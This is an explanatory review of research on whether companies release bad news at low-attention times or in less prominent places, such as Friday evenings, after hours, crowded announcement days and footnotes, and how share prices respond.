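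Part of that difference is the normal Friday lull, so Liu and Peng compared days with an earnings announcement to the same weekday without one. An announcement raised attention by 4.28 percentage points on a Friday and by 5.78 on other weekdays. They reported a statistically significant difference of 1.03 points, although the two figures are 1.5 points apart. On either figure, Friday announcements still drew extra searches, but fewer than announcements on other weekdays.

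Selection bias could affect this result too, because the weekday comparison does not follow the same companies across days. Liu and Peng found that an announcement raised attention by 15.4 percentage points for the largest companies and by only 1.32 for the smallest. If smaller companies announce on Fridays more often, as they did in DellaVigna and Pollet's full sample, Friday announcements will draw fewer searches even if nobody is distracted.

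It is also unclear whose attention these searches measure. They probably reflect the attention of individual investors more, since professionals are more likely to get results from a data service than by typing a symbol into Google. Timing is another difficulty, because Liu and Peng matched after-hours announcements with searches on the next trading day, so they measured attention to Friday-evening news on the following Monday.

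deHaan and colleagues, however, did not find lower attention on Fridays, and one of them, Jake Thornock, told IR Impact that companies announcing on a Friday tended to get more downloads of their 8-K filings. People who download a filing are probably more committed readers than people who search for a company's stock symbol. Casual interest could therefore fall before the weekend while committed investors keep reading filings as usual, in which case the fall would have little effect on the price.

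### Tests since 2020

Chapple, Duong and Truong (2021), in *Are Friday Announcements Special in a Continuous Disclosure Environment?*, looked for a Friday effect in Australia. Listed companies there must generally disclose important information as soon as they know it, so they have less freedom to hold it until a Friday. The researchers found no sign that investors paid less attention to Friday announcements.

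They write in their abstract that the Friday effect in the United States disappears after correction for selection bias, except in earnings announcements. Michaely and colleagues had concluded that it disappeared for earnings as well. This disagreement concerns the most important case, because DellaVigna and Pollet studied earnings announcements. The Australian result doesn't settle it, because a market with stricter disclosure rules may differ from the American one in other ways.

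Friday announcers may also be unusual mainly because Friday announcements are rare in the United States. *Earnings Announcement Timing in Selected Equity Markets* (Brandner, Theissen and Palan, 2023) cites earlier research showing that Friday's share of US earnings announcements fell from 18% in the 1970s to 6% in the early 2000s. In the paper's own data on leading companies from 2001 to 2021, the share was 8% in Britain, 11% in Germany and 16% in France. In Japan it was 27%, the highest of any weekday. The paper studied what news companies released on each day, but did not study how prices responded. Japan would be a useful place to test the price response because Friday announcers are not a small minority there.

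Even within one company, Friday announcements may differ from Tuesday ones in ways that the earnings surprise does not capture, because the company may choose Friday for a particular kind of news. A better test would use Fridays that the company did not choose.

In *Calendar rotations*, Noh, So and Verdi (2021) developed a way to find changes in timing of this kind from the weekday on which a month begins. Suppose a company always reports on the fifteenth working day of the month. If there are no holidays, that day is a Friday when the month begins on a Monday, and a Monday when the month begins on a Tuesday. The company follows the same routine in both cases, so a difference in the price response is much less likely to come from the kind of company or the news it wanted to hide.

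## Does news attract less attention after hours and on crowded days?

By most measures it does, although the differences are modest and may not slow the price response. The question about evenings goes back to 1982, when Patell and Wolfson found that companies tended to release good news while the stock exchange was open and bad news after it closed. They suspected that evening news got less attention because traders had stopped work, but recognized that it might get more because people had all night to read it.

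### Counting readers

deHaan and colleagues counted things people do when they notice an announcement. They used 120,165 quarterly earnings announcements by US companies from 2000 to 2011. To be included, an announcement needed at least two databases to agree on whether it came before or after the close of trading. They had four measures of attention:

- the number of news articles about the results within 24 hours, which averaged 4.5
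- how quickly analysts revised their forecasts, which took 3.1 weekdays on average
- downloads of the company's 8-K filings on the day of the announcement and the next day, compared with the same weekdays over the previous seven weeks
- Google searches for the company's stock-market symbol that week and the week after, compared with earlier weeks

They compared each company with itself to limit selection bias, and adjusted for how good or bad the news was. To measure crowding, they ranked days by how many companies reported and divided the announcements into ten groups.

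The table compares announcements after the close with earlier ones, the busiest tenth with the quietest, and Fridays with other weekdays.

| | After the close | Busiest days | Fridays |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | −7% | −12% | no clear difference |
| Speed of analysts' revisions | −7% | −4% | no clear difference |
| Downloads of filings | −19% | −30% | +15% |
| Google searches | 0% | −2% | no clear difference |

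For an average company, 7% fewer articles means one fewer article every three quarters. Downloads fall by more. A typical announcement had 49 over the two days, and an evening release would lose about nine of them.

Some of these figures are probably too high. deHaan and colleagues estimated the effect of moving up one group in the crowding ranking and multiplied it by ten, but there are only nine steps from the quietest group to the busiest. Multiplying by nine and converting from logarithms to percentages gives a fall in downloads of about 24% on the busiest days.

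Part of the 19% after-hours difference in downloads could come from a shorter counting period. The two-day count covers 40 hours if a company reports at 8 a.m., but less than 32 if it reports at 4:30 p.m., when the first working day is almost over. The researchers describe an eight-hour correction for analysts' revisions but none for downloads.

The Friday estimates hold crowding constant. Fewer companies usually report on Fridays, so a company that moved its results from a busy Thursday to a Friday could expect more attention both from the change of day and from the lighter crowding. Liu and Peng did find a smaller increase in searches for Friday announcements, but they counted searches daily, while deHaan and colleagues used weekly counts, which would miss a lull of a day or two.

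### Does changing the slot attract attention?

A company that moves its announcement to a quiet slot gains nothing if people notice the move. deHaan and colleagues tested this by looking separately at companies that had changed slot since the previous quarter. Those that had just moved to the evening still got about 7% fewer articles and about 20% fewer downloads than they would have earlier in the day. Attention was also lower in the evening for companies with a history of such moves.

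One reason may be that changes are common. From one quarter to the next, 53% of companies changed the weekday of their announcement, and 15% switched between announcing before, during and after trading hours. Over a year, about 25% changed their time of day at least once. Although only 7.6% of announcements fell on a Friday, just over half of the companies reported on at least one Friday during the 12 years.

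Managers can also predict crowded days, since the weekday and the time of year explained about 90% of the variation in how busy a day was.

### Time to read

Evening announcements could get less attention and still affect the price quickly. In 2017 the investor Warren Buffett told his shareholders that his company would keep publishing its reports late on Fridays or early on Saturdays, to give them "maximum time for analysis" before the market opened on Monday. In *The Speed of the Market Reaction to Pre-Open versus Post-Close Earnings Announcements*, Lyle, Rigsby and colleagues (2018) tested his reasoning on the more common choice between releasing earnings in the evening and releasing them early the next morning.

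The study covered 85,875 announcements from 2006 to 2015, of which 52% came after the close and 48% before the opening. Share prices responded more slowly to the morning announcements, with a weaker response on the first trading day and a stronger one over the next few days. Prices also stayed unusually volatile for at least four days. Analysts, journalists and people downloading filings were slower to react to morning news too. These results held when the researchers matched similar companies and when they left out crowded days.

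A manager who reports in the evening to slow a fall in the share price would want the opposite. Both sets of results can be true if fewer people follow evening news but those who trade on it use the night to work out what it means. An evening release would then reduce press coverage without protecting the share price, which would suit a manager who worries more about reputation.

### Prices on crowded days

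For crowded days, the evidence from prices agrees better with the evidence on attention. In *Driven to Distraction* (2007), Hirshleifer, Lim and Teoh tested whether other companies' results distract investors. For each US earnings announcement from 1995 to 2004, they counted how many companies reported on the same day. The average day had 121 announcements, but a tenth of days had 20 or fewer and another tenth had 290 or more.

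They sorted each quarter's announcements into ten groups by the number of other announcements that day, and separately into ten groups by earnings surprise. They then measured the gap in abnormal returns between the best and worst news, over two trading days for the immediate response and over the next 60 for the delayed response.

| | Immediate gap | Delayed gap | Total | Delayed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
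| Quietest days | 7.07 points | 2.81 points | 9.88 points | 28% |
| Busiest days | 5.67 points | 7.41 points | 13.08 points | 57% |

The immediate response was a fifth weaker on the busiest days, and the delayed response was more than twice as strong. The immediate response was also about 20% weaker in a regression that controlled for company size, analyst coverage and the time of year. The version published in 2009 describes the immediate reaction as "much weaker" and the later drift as "much stronger" on crowded days.

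Hirshleifer and colleagues argue that both changes are hard to explain without distraction, because if companies' results were just less informative on busy days, both responses should be weaker. But the total response is a third larger on busy days, so something other than distraction probably contributes. DellaVigna and Pollet found the same mismatch for Fridays. The drift also did not rise steadily from the quietest group to the busiest, which Hirshleifer and colleagues thought might reflect differences between the companies in each group. Their main regression adjusts for several such differences but does not compare each company with itself, which removed the Friday effect when Michaely and colleagues did it.

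Results from other industries distracted investors more than results from the company's own industry. This makes sense if one film studio's report helps investors understand another's, while a bank's report only takes up their time.

Crowding had a larger effect on good news than on bad, which is the most important detail for a manager with bad news. Hirshleifer and colleagues suggest that this is because individual investors tend to buy shares they notice, even when the news is bad. Their buying supports the share price after a disappointing announcement. On a busy day fewer of them notice the company, so it loses some of that support, which offsets part of what it gains from sellers being distracted.

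### How much worse is the news?

Companies release worse news at these times on average, but the usual percentage comparisons make the difference look enormous. deHaan and colleagues write that earnings surprises are 70% lower after hours, 190% lower on Fridays and 100% lower on the busiest days than on the quietest.

These are percentages of the average surprise, which was very close to zero, at −0.1% of the share price. Friday surprises were lower than those on other weekdays by 0.19% of the share price, and

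0.19 / 0.1 = 190%

If a share costs $20, the average surprise is a shortfall of 2 cents, and the differences are as follows.

| | Reported as | Share of price | On a $20 share |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the close | 70% lower | 0.07% | 1.4 cents |
| Fridays | 190% lower | 0.19% | 3.8 cents |
| Busiest days | 100% lower | 0.10% | 2 cents |

If the average surprise had been −0.01% of the price, the same 3.8-cent difference would have counted as "1,900% lower". A better comparison is with the usual variation in surprises. Their standard deviation was 1.5% of the share price, or 30 cents on a $20 share, so the Friday difference is about an eighth of a standard deviation.

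An average also can't show whether most Friday announcements are slightly worse or a few are much worse. Most companies in the sample beat their forecasts slightly, and a minority with large shortfalls pulled the average below zero.

The difference also appears when companies change when they report. Relative to the previous quarter, earnings surprises at companies that moved to a Friday were lower by 0.16% of the share price than at companies that did not switch to or from Friday. At companies that moved away from a Friday, they were higher by 0.12%. deHaan and colleagues found similar results for evenings and crowded days, and concluded that companies also choose times when more people are reading to draw attention to good news. But a company that reports on a Friday after one bad quarter and then returns to its usual Tuesday would produce the same pattern, because its results will often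 have recovered by then.

### Short notice and early warning

Companies can also give people less time to prepare by setting the date of an announcement late. For 54,946 announcements from 2006 to 2011, deHaan and colleagues had data on when the company set the date. About a quarter of companies gave a week's notice or less, and 3.4% did not confirm the date until the day itself.

Companies tended to give shorter notice of worse news. A company that gives one week's notice instead of two is estimated to have a surprise about 0.05% of the share price lower, or 1 cent on a $20 share. The effect on attention was small. Halving the notice was associated with about 2% fewer downloads and slightly slower revisions by analysts, and made no clear difference to articles or searches. In this smaller sample, the news was no longer clearly worse after hours, and the Friday difference was about half as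 large as before.

A company's choice of date can also signal bad news before the announcement. The share price falls by 0.28% when a company schedules a Friday announcement, and by 0.37% if it sets the date after the quarter has ended, when its managers probably know the results. Between the scheduling and the day before the announcement, shares in companies that had chosen a Friday lost about 0.4% relative to the market. The loss was about 0.3% for companies that had chosen an evening, although this estimate is less certain, and companies that had chosen a busy day also underperformed the market. Investors may have read the timing as a warning, or they may have learned of the bad news in other ways.

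### Bad forecasts on days of economic news

Major economic news might distract investors as much as a crowd of earnings announcements does. In an unpublished draft, *The Strategic Timing of Management Earnings Forecasts*, Kasznik and Kremer (2014) studied companies' forecasts of their own profits. These forecasts are voluntary and rarely follow a fixed schedule, so managers can time them more freely than earnings announcements.

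The draft covers 21,843 forecasts from 1995 to 2007, of which 7,052 were worse than analysts expected and 2,608 were better. It compares them with two kinds of news that managers can anticipate. One is the interest-rate decision that the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, makes at eight scheduled meetings a year. The other is the government's monthly jobs report, which usually comes out on the first Friday of the month.

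Companies issued 7.7% of their bad forecasts on days of Federal Reserve meetings, compared with 5.8% of their good ones. The shares for jobs-report days were 3.7% and 2.9%. With controls for the weekday, month and year, the estimates imply about a third more bad forecasts on both kinds of day, although a footnote puts the increase at about 20%. Good forecasts did not clearly increase. A general preference for Fridays does not explain the pattern, since companies issued fewer forecasts, good or bad, on Fridays without a jobs report than on other weekdays.

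Share prices responded to the bad forecasts just as strongly on these days. They fell by an average of 10.4% over two days when the forecast coincided with a Federal Reserve meeting and by 9.95% when it did not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. There was almost no further drift in either case. The researchers also found no sign of a weaker immediate response or a stronger delayed one on jobs-report days.

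Two differences may explain why this seems to conflict with the evidence from crowded earnings days. A forecast that takes 10% off a share price is bigger news than most earnings announcements, and investors may notice it whatever else is happening. A jobs report also doesn't add to the accounts an analyst has to read, as another company's earnings announcement does.

Kasznik and Kremer offer two explanations for why managers would choose these days if doing so doesn't change the price response. One is that it reduces the risk of a lawsuit after a sudden fall in the share price. Economic news tends to move the whole market, so if a company's shares fall 10% on a day when the market falls 2%, its lawyers can blame the economy for part of the loss. If the market rises 2% instead, the shares may fall only 6%, which may attract fewer lawsuits. This would work even if every investor paid full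 attention.

The other explanation is that managers wrongly believe investors will be distracted. Companies at greater risk of being sued were more likely to issue bad forecasts on these days, but this fits both explanations. A manager who expects investors to be distracted also expects a smaller fall in the share price and a lower chance of a lawsuit.

Share options help to distinguish the two explanations. An option lets an executive buy shares later at the price on the day the company grants it, so executives who are about to receive options benefit from a low price that day. Companies whose chief executive was due a grant within 45 days were less likely to issue bad forecasts on days of economic news. That suggests managers believed that issuing bad forecasts on those days would reduce the fall in the share price, as the mistaken-belief explanation requires. But these executives also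 had a reason to release bad news before the grant, and may not have had time to wait for the next Federal Reserve meeting.

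## Do managers choose these moments on purpose?

Bad news can cluster at quiet times even if no one means to hide it. DellaVigna and Pollet found that earnings were 45% more likely to fall short of analysts' forecasts when they were announced on a Friday. Managers may have picked those Fridays to escape notice. But weak companies may report on Fridays out of habit, a bad quarter's results may take longer to prepare, and some managers may want to give investors the weekend to read the results.

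### Companies that change their timing

Doyle and Magilke (2009), in *The Timing of Earnings Announcements*, studied only companies that switched between times, because companies that always report at the same time can distort the comparison. Suppose Company A, which is in decline, always reports in the evening and misses its forecast by an average of 10 cents a share. Company B always reports in the morning and beats its forecast by an average of 2 cents. Evening news is then 12 cents worse than morning news, although neither company chose its time based on its results. Company C reports at both times, so researchers can check whether its managers save bad results for the evening.

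Doyle and Magilke kept the companies like C and found no sign that they reported worse news after the close or on Fridays. Earlier researchers may therefore have mistaken fixed habits for concealment. Such habits are common. Apple almost always reports within half an hour of the closing bell, and GE almost always at 6:30 in the morning, according to Kellogg Insight's *Traders Are Surprisingly Slow to Respond to Off-Hours Earnings Announcements*. Location also affects when companies report. A Californian company that wants to report before the New York market opens has to do it before 6:30 a.m. local time, and companies in the eastern and central United States are less likely than others to report after the close.

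deHaan and colleagues later came to a different conclusion, since they found slightly worse news at companies that had just moved to a Friday. They had a larger sample, and the difference was only about 3 cents on a $20 share, which is easy to miss in a smaller one.

Following switchers removes differences between companies, but not differences between one company's quarters. If Company C has to write down the value of a factory, the extra work may keep its accountants from finishing until Friday evening instead of Thursday morning. C would then release worse news on Friday evenings even if nobody there had thought about who would be reading. Researchers need evidence about what else managers did, or about news that accountants don't have to prepare, to infer a motive.

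Companies that switch from their usual announcement time don't seem to gain much from it. *Strategic timing of earnings announcements?* estimates separately for each company how far its share price moves for a given earnings surprise. This response varied widely between companies, but it was no smaller when a company left its usual time.

### Friday evenings

A shortage of working journalists cannot be the only reason managers choose Fridays for bad news, because the pattern continued after round-the-clock financial news arrived. *Around-the-Clock Media Coverage and the Timing of Earnings Announcements* (Bagnoli, Clement and Watts, 2006) found that bad news still dominated Fridays, although the change in coverage did alter the time of day when companies announced earnings. Companies made only 27% of their announcements during trading hours, compared with 67% in earlier research.

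Michaely and colleagues looked at weekdays and times of day together, and concluded that only Friday-evening announcements fit rational opportunism, meaning a deliberate choice that managers could expect to benefit from. The worst earnings news came out then, and the largest delayed response followed. They also found several differences in how companies behaved:

- insiders, such as executives and directors, traded afterwards in the direction of the news, for example selling after bad results
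- companies made the announcement later in the evening than they did on other days
- they were less likely to hold a conference call, at which analysts can ask questions
- major restructurings were relatively more likely to follow

Some of this has an ordinary explanation. Johnsen (2017), in a summary of the research for an investment firm, notes that these companies were smaller than others and had fewer analysts and institutional shareholders. A company that hardly any analysts follow has less reason to hold a call, and a company in trouble is likely to restructure whatever day it reports.

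The delayed response is also questionable, because the same researchers had found no difference in the price response in a matched comparison with other evening announcements.

The insider trading is harder to explain away. Many companies forbid their executives to trade in the weeks before results, so a burst of trading afterwards is normal on any day. But an executive who sells after a bad announcement presumably expects the price to fall further, so the selling is evidence that some insiders believed the market had not yet absorbed the news. It doesn't prove that the same people chose the evening to slow the market's reaction, or that most Friday-evening announcers did.

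### News that arrives without a schedule

Hidden motives are hard to detect in the timing of quarterly results because investors expect the results and usually know the date in advance. Segal and Segal (2016), in *Are managers strategic in reporting non-earnings news?*, studied 8-K filings about other events, such as a cancelled contract or an executive's departure. These events are mostly unexpected, and accountants don't have to close a quarter before the company reports them, so accounting delays can't explain most of the timing.

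They started with 576,912 filings from 2005 to 2013. Like Doyle and Magilke, they dropped companies that never changed their timing, and after further exclusions they had 167,470 filings by 5,685 listed companies. A computer scored each filing by counting words from standard lists of positive and negative financial terms:

news score = (positive words − negative words) / total words

Companies used slightly more negative language in filings made after trading hours. Negative words outnumbered positive ones by 0.646 per 100 words in those filings and by 0.612 in others, a difference of one extra negative word in about 2,900. The difference was larger for voluntary news, at about one in 560, which makes sense because companies have more freedom over when to release it.

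Word counts are an imprecise measure. In Segal and Segal's check, a model that included the score explained only 0.4% of the variation in price responses. They therefore also looked at types of events that are inherently bad. The table shows the share of filings that companies made at each time. The averages in the last row are calculated from their figures. The last trading day of the week is usually a Friday.

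| | After hours | Last trading day | After hours on the last trading day |
|---|---|---|---|
| All non-earnings 8-Ks | 51% | 21% | 10% |
| Six kinds of bad news | 62% | 26% | 16% |
| Delisting notices only | 66% | 30% | 21% |
| The other five kinds | 59% | 23% | 13% |

A delisting notice is a warning from a stock exchange that a company no longer meets the exchange's rules. These notices make up about two-fifths of the bad-news filings and account for most of the excess on Friday evenings. The exchange decides when to send them, so its timetable may partly explain that excess. But the preference for evenings held for every kind of bad news on the list.

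### Is it to give investors time?

Managers might release bad news in the evening to hide it, or because bad news often has a large effect on the price and they want investors to have time to study it before they trade. Segal and Segal tested these explanations by comparing filings followed by the largest price rises, which averaged 9% over three days, with filings followed by the smallest falls, which averaged 0.4%. If managers wanted to give investors time, they should have been more likely to release the very good news in the evening. Companies were instead more likely to release the slightly bad news after hours or on the last day of the week.

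This counts against the time-to-read explanation, although the test is rough. A 0.4% fall over three days is small enough to be chance, so many of these filings may have contained no bad news. Time to read probably matters for some filings, because companies were more likely to file after hours when an 8-K covered several events and when more analysts followed the company. Neither pattern suggests an attempt to escape notice.

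A comparison with unlisted companies provides better evidence of a motive. Some companies have to file 8-Ks although their shares don't trade on an exchange. They also have lawyers, deadlines and office hours, but no daily share price to protect. If bad news simply took longer to draft and approve, they too should file it later in the day. Segal and Segal examined 137,647 of their filings and found that the language was, if anything, slightly less negative after hours, whereas listed companies' filings were more negative. Small listed companies were just as likely as other listed companies to report bad news at quiet times, so the fact that listed companies tend to be larger doesn't seem to explain the difference.

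There are two exceptions. On Friday evenings, both listed and unlisted companies reported worse compulsory news, which suggests an ordinary cause such as an end-of-week deadline. When Segal and Segal included only companies that had switched reporting hours for the same kind of event within the same year, the link between bad news and evenings remained for voluntary news but was no longer clear for compulsory news. The case for deliberate timing is therefore strongest for voluntary news, where companies had the most choice.

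### Mixing good news with bad

Companies can also release other news at the same time. Segal and Segal, who call this bundling, looked for 8-Ks that combined compulsory news of one kind with voluntary news of the other. When the compulsory news was bad, 48% of the listed companies' bundled filings contained good voluntary news, compared with 44% for unlisted companies. When the compulsory news was good, the figure was 58% for both groups. So listed companies added good news more often than unlisted ones only when the compulsory news was bad.

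The difference is 4 percentage points, and most of these filings contained no such mixture. Companies that tended to release bad news at quiet times were also more likely to bundle, as one would expect if some managers would use any available method. But after allowing for company size and complexity, those companies were not clearly more likely to add good voluntary news to bad compulsory news, which is the combination a manager would use to soften the bad news.

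A company can try to draw attention away from bad news by issuing a press release about something unrelated. The University of Notre Dame's *Companies hide negative news by issuing unrelated press releases alongside SEC filings* describes a study of nearly 50,000 non-earnings 8-Ks filed from 2005 to 2018 on days when the company also issued a press release. When the 8-K contained bad news, the press release tended to be about something else and easier to read. Share prices then reflected the bad news more slowly, according to the American Accounting Association's summary, and companies used unrelated releases more often when insiders were about to sell shares. Coincidence would not explain why the practice was more common before insiders sold.

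### Choosing to be late

Delay, unlike a quiet hour, can work against a company that wants to go unnoticed, because investors may ask why the results are late.

Johnson and So (2018), in *Time Will Tell*, compared the dates companies scheduled for their earnings announcements with the dates one would have expected. Companies that scheduled later than expected announced worse news than those that scheduled earlier. The schedules were public weeks ahead, but share prices did not reflect this information until the earnings were announced.

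Option prices adjusted correctly when a company set the date of its earnings announcement, so investors had noticed the schedule. An option's price depends on how much the share price is likely to move before the option expires, so it matters whether the announcement comes before or after it expires. Traders had worked out when the share price would move sharply, but not that it was more likely to fall. This is close to Hirshleifer and colleagues' model, in which some people receive information but don't ask why a company has behaved as it has. deHaan and colleagues did find a small fall in the share price when companies scheduled an announcement for a Friday, so investors may draw the right conclusion from some choices of date and miss it in others.

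The pattern does not show that managers were stalling, because a bad quarter also makes more work. The company may have to revalue assets, estimate losses on a failed project or settle an argument with its auditors. Kyndryl was openly late because of weaknesses in its financial reporting. Extra work and reluctance both lead to later dates for worse news, so Johnson and So's evidence fits either explanation.

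### Withholding bad news

Researchers can't observe when managers first learn of a problem, so it is hard to tell whether they held the news back. In *Do Managers Withhold Bad News?*, Kothari, Shu and Wysocki (2009) looked for evidence of withholding in how much share prices moved in response to news. Suppose a company's managers learn something worth $1 a share every month, and it is equally likely to be good or bad. They release good news at once but hold bad news until it adds up to $3. Investors will see rises of $1 and occasional falls of $3, even though each piece of news was worth $1.

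The researchers studied dividend changes and managers' own profit forecasts, both of which managers have some choice in timing. They found that prices fell further after bad news than they rose after good news, and concluded that managers delay bad news on average.

The same pattern could arise without any withholding. When the paper was still a draft, Finance Professor Blog (2006) pointed out that investors may dislike a loss more than they enjoy an equal gain, which would make prices fall further even if managers reported everything at once. Some bad news, such as a failed drug trial, also arrives in one large piece.

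Bao and colleagues (2019), in *Do managers disclose or withhold bad news?*, tried to measure the hidden news more directly. They assumed that managers knew something bad when short selling was unusually heavy, because short sellers make money when a share price falls and so have a reason to find out about a company's problems. These companies issued fewer bad-news forecasts and bad-news 8-Ks, when they should have issued more if managers disclosed such news promptly.

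Managers withheld less when the risk of a lawsuit was greater, and more when they had stronger reasons to support the share price. This suggests a deliberate choice, because a delay caused only by slow accounting would not depend on what managers stood to gain. The weak point is the assumption about short sellers, who may be wrong or may know things that managers don't.

Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal surveyed and interviewed more than 400 executives for *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting* (2005). Some finance chiefs said they delayed bad news in the hope that business would improve and they would never have to release it. Others said they released it quickly to avoid lawsuits and earn a reputation for openness. The admissions of delay are more informative than the claims of openness, because executives have little reason to invent a motive that makes them look bad.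 But an executive who delays bad news in the hope of a better quarter isn't necessarily waiting for a time when fewer people are paying attention.

### What lawsuits explain

Legal risk may also influence the timing, but it mostly encourages companies to disclose early. Shareholders who sue over a fall in the share price often claim that the company knew about the problem and kept quiet. An early warning weakens that claim and means fewer people buy shares before learning of the problem.

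Accounting researcher Dain Donelson and his colleagues estimated that companies that warned of poor results in the last few weeks of a quarter were 45 times more likely to face a shareholder lawsuit than those that warned in the first few weeks, according to IR Impact's *IR Papers* (2011). The figure may exaggerate the benefit of a prompt warning. Donelson acknowledged that the researchers could not observe when a company received the bad news, and a company that learns of a problem in the final week cannot warn earlier.

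Fear of lawsuits therefore can't easily explain why a company would hold back bad news. It might explain why a company would choose a particular day to release it. Kasznik and Kremer suggested this for days of economic news, when a company can blame the market for part of a fall in its share price. Being sued may have a different effect. *Does litigation change managers' beliefs* (Billings et al., 2021) cites research suggesting that managers disclose less after shareholders have sued them over earnings disclosures, perhaps because they come to believe that even honest statements cause trouble.

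### Who gains, and for how long?

Releasing bad news at a quiet hour appears to help a company's share price only a little. Segal and Segal matched each bad-news filing made after hours with one made at an earlier time of day in the same year, about the same kind of event and with a similar news score. The price responses were not clearly different, and the same was true for filings made on the last trading day of the week or that evening. When a company announced that investors could no longer rely on its earlier accounts, its shares fell about 3 percentage points further if the announcement came after hours.

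They call the result puzzling, because managers seem to go to some trouble for no benefit. One explanation they suggest is that managers never find out how the market would have responded at another time, so they can keep believing that announcing in the evening helped.

The comparison may also understate the benefit. If managers save the most serious news for the evening, and word count doesn't measure how serious the news is, then an equal fall in price after worse news would mean that the evening did reduce the response. Segal and Segal also measured returns over one and three days, so they would have missed a delayed response like the one that followed Friday-evening earnings.

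Executives who sell their own shares have more to gain from timing news than the company does, because they need the price to stay high only until the sale. Meng (2022), in a doctoral dissertation, found that before selling shares, chief executives held back bad news that their companies had to disclose, but did not speed up good news. *Insider Trading and Strategic Disclosure (2020)* studied sales under plans that executives set up in advance. It found instead that companies released more good news than usual on the days of the sales, and that prices fell back after heavy selling.

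Good news can coincide with a planned sale without anyone arranging it. Under these plans, brokers often have instructions to sell once the share reaches a certain price, so good news can trigger the sale. This can also help explain why the price later falls, since a price trigger leads to sales when the price is temporarily high. Meng's finding is harder to explain this way, because a price trigger does not keep bad news out of a filing.

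The advantage lasts until the share price fully reflects the bad news. If a company withholds the news or schedules its announcement late, that may happen as soon as it reports. If it announces the news quietly, that may take weeks or months. By DellaVigna and Pollet's figures for very bad news, an executive who sold $1 million of shares two days after a Friday announcement would have avoided a further loss of about $33,600, compared with about $11,600 after an announcement on another weekday, assuming the day caused the whole difference. The sale would generally be legal because the news was already public, and whoever bought the shares would bear the loss.

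## Do readers miss bad news placed in footnotes, exhibits and long filings?

A share price can change when old news moves to a more visible place. In the 1990s EntreMed, a small American biotechnology company, was developing two drugs that shrank tumours in mice by cutting off the tumours' blood supply. The journal *Nature* published results for one of them in late November 1997, and several newspapers, including the New York Times, reported on the research. *EntreMed Stock Rides Wave of Optimism About 2 Drugs*, in the Los Angeles Times, reported that the company's shares rose 28% to $15.25 on 28 November, which implies a price of about $11.90 before the news. By Friday 1 May 1998 the shares were back at $12.

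On Sunday 3 May the New York Times put the drugs on its front page. The shares reached $85 on Monday and closed at $51.81, more than four times Friday's price, and other biotechnology shares rose too. EntreMed's shares closed above $30 in the three weeks that followed. The company's finance chief told reporters that the article had made more people aware of the research, and that new findings had nothing to do with the rise. In a 2001 study of the case, Huberman and Regev concluded that public attention alone had raised the price permanently.

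The case doesn't show which price was right. Investors may have undervalued the drugs at $12 or overvalued them at $52, and one analyst thought at the time that people had become overexcited. Some investors may also have reasoned that editors would not put mouse experiments on the front page unless experts were impressed. The case also involved good news becoming more prominent, whereas a company with bad news wants it to be less prominent.

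### One set of facts, two prices

Hirshleifer and Teoh (2002), in *Limited Attention, Information Disclosure, and Financial Reporting*, cite Huberman and Regev's study as some of the most striking evidence of limited attention. They present a model in which the same information leads to different prices depending on its format. As in DellaVigna and Pollet's model, the price is a weighted average of what two groups of investors believe:

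price = κ × (inattentive investors' estimate) + (1 − κ) × (attentive investors' estimate)

The weight κ equals the share of investors who are inattentive, provided attentive and inattentive investors consider the company equally risky. All investors in this model have the company's report, but the inattentive ones use only the parts that stand out. They may read the main tables without the notes, or a filing without its exhibits (attached documents such as contracts and press releases). They assume a simple value, such as zero, for anything they overlook.

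Suppose a company will be worth $50 a share at the end of the year, before a cost of $5 a share that it has already committed to pay. If it describes the cost only in a note and 40% of investors overlook it, the price is

0.4 × $50 + 0.6 × $45 = $47

If the company deducts the cost from its profit instead, perhaps only 10% overlook it, and the share price is $45.50. The company publishes the same facts either way, but its share price is $1.50 higher when the cost is in a note.

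Hirshleifer and Teoh assume that an investor who values the share at $50 learns nothing from seeing it trade at $47, although he could, because he thinks he has considered everything and that other people are making the mistake.

Reporting a cost more prominently does not always make the share price more accurate. When Hirshleifer and Teoh applied their model to employee share options, they found that investors overvalue companies that only disclose the cost of the options and undervalue companies that deduct the full cost from profit at once. The undervaluation probably occurs because investors who look only at the profit figure expect the same deduction every year.

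Their predictions about share prices require investors to be inattentive, but their predictions about how managers present news require only that managers believe investors are inattentive. Managers may therefore try to hide bad news in footnotes even if investors notice it there. Similarly, Segal and Segal found that companies filed bad news in the evening without any clear benefit to the share price.

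### Headline, body or footnote

The most direct evidence from real markets comes from restatements, which are corrections to accounts a company has already published. *Stealth Disclosure of Accounting Restatements* (Files, Swanson and Tse, 2009) compared companies that announced a restatement in the headline of a press release with companies that put it lower down. Companies that gave it medium prominence typically used the headline for their quarterly results and discussed the error in the body of the release. Those that gave it the least prominence changed the previous year's figures in a table and briefly explained the change in a footnote.

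Bansal (2009), who covered the study for Reuters, says the sample was 381 companies that announced restatements between January 1997 and June 2002 because of serious irregularities. The table shows what happened to them, with both returns measured from the day before the announcement.

| | Headline | Body | Footnote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 157 | 189 | 35 |
| Return to the day after | −8.3% | −4.0% | −1.5% |
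| Return to 20 days after | −7.9% | −6.4% | −3.2% |
| Sued by shareholders | 27% | 16% | 0% |

The first reaction was more than five times as large for a headline as for a footnote. Shares in the headline group then recovered slightly while the others kept falling. By the end of the 20 days, the gap between the headline and body groups had shrunk from 4.3 percentage points to 1.5, and the remaining gap could easily be due to chance.

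Managers chose how prominently to announce each restatement, so the comparison is open to selection bias. A company that has misstated its revenue for three years will find it harder to use a footnote than one that has misclassified a small expense. Files and colleagues therefore adjusted for the size of the restatement, the seriousness of the violation and other differences. Companies with less prominent announcements still had a clearly smaller fall in their share price over the three days. But once they allowed for seriousness, prominence no longer had a clear effect on the return over the longer period. Less prominent placement seems to have delayed the fall more than it reduced it.

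They also checked whether fresh news caused the later fall. Share prices showed no clear drift on average at companies with further news in the 20 days, but fell another 3.7% at companies without any, so investors were probably still working out what the original press release meant. Most of the drift was in companies that at least three analysts followed, which is surprising if analysts read everything on the first day. The analysts may have found the correction a few days late and then explained it to everyone else.

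The effect on lawsuits may matter more to managers, and the later fall in the price did not cancel it. After adjusting for other differences, Files and colleagues estimated that moving the news down one level cut the odds of a lawsuit by about half. If a company that puts the news in the headline has a 27% chance of being sued, halving the odds from 27 to 73 to 13.5 to 73 lowers that chance to about 16%, which matches the actual rate for companies that put the news in the body of the release.

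The zero rate for footnotes is less reliable because only 35 companies used them. Even if shareholders normally sued 5% of such companies, there would be a one in six chance of seeing no lawsuits in a group that small.

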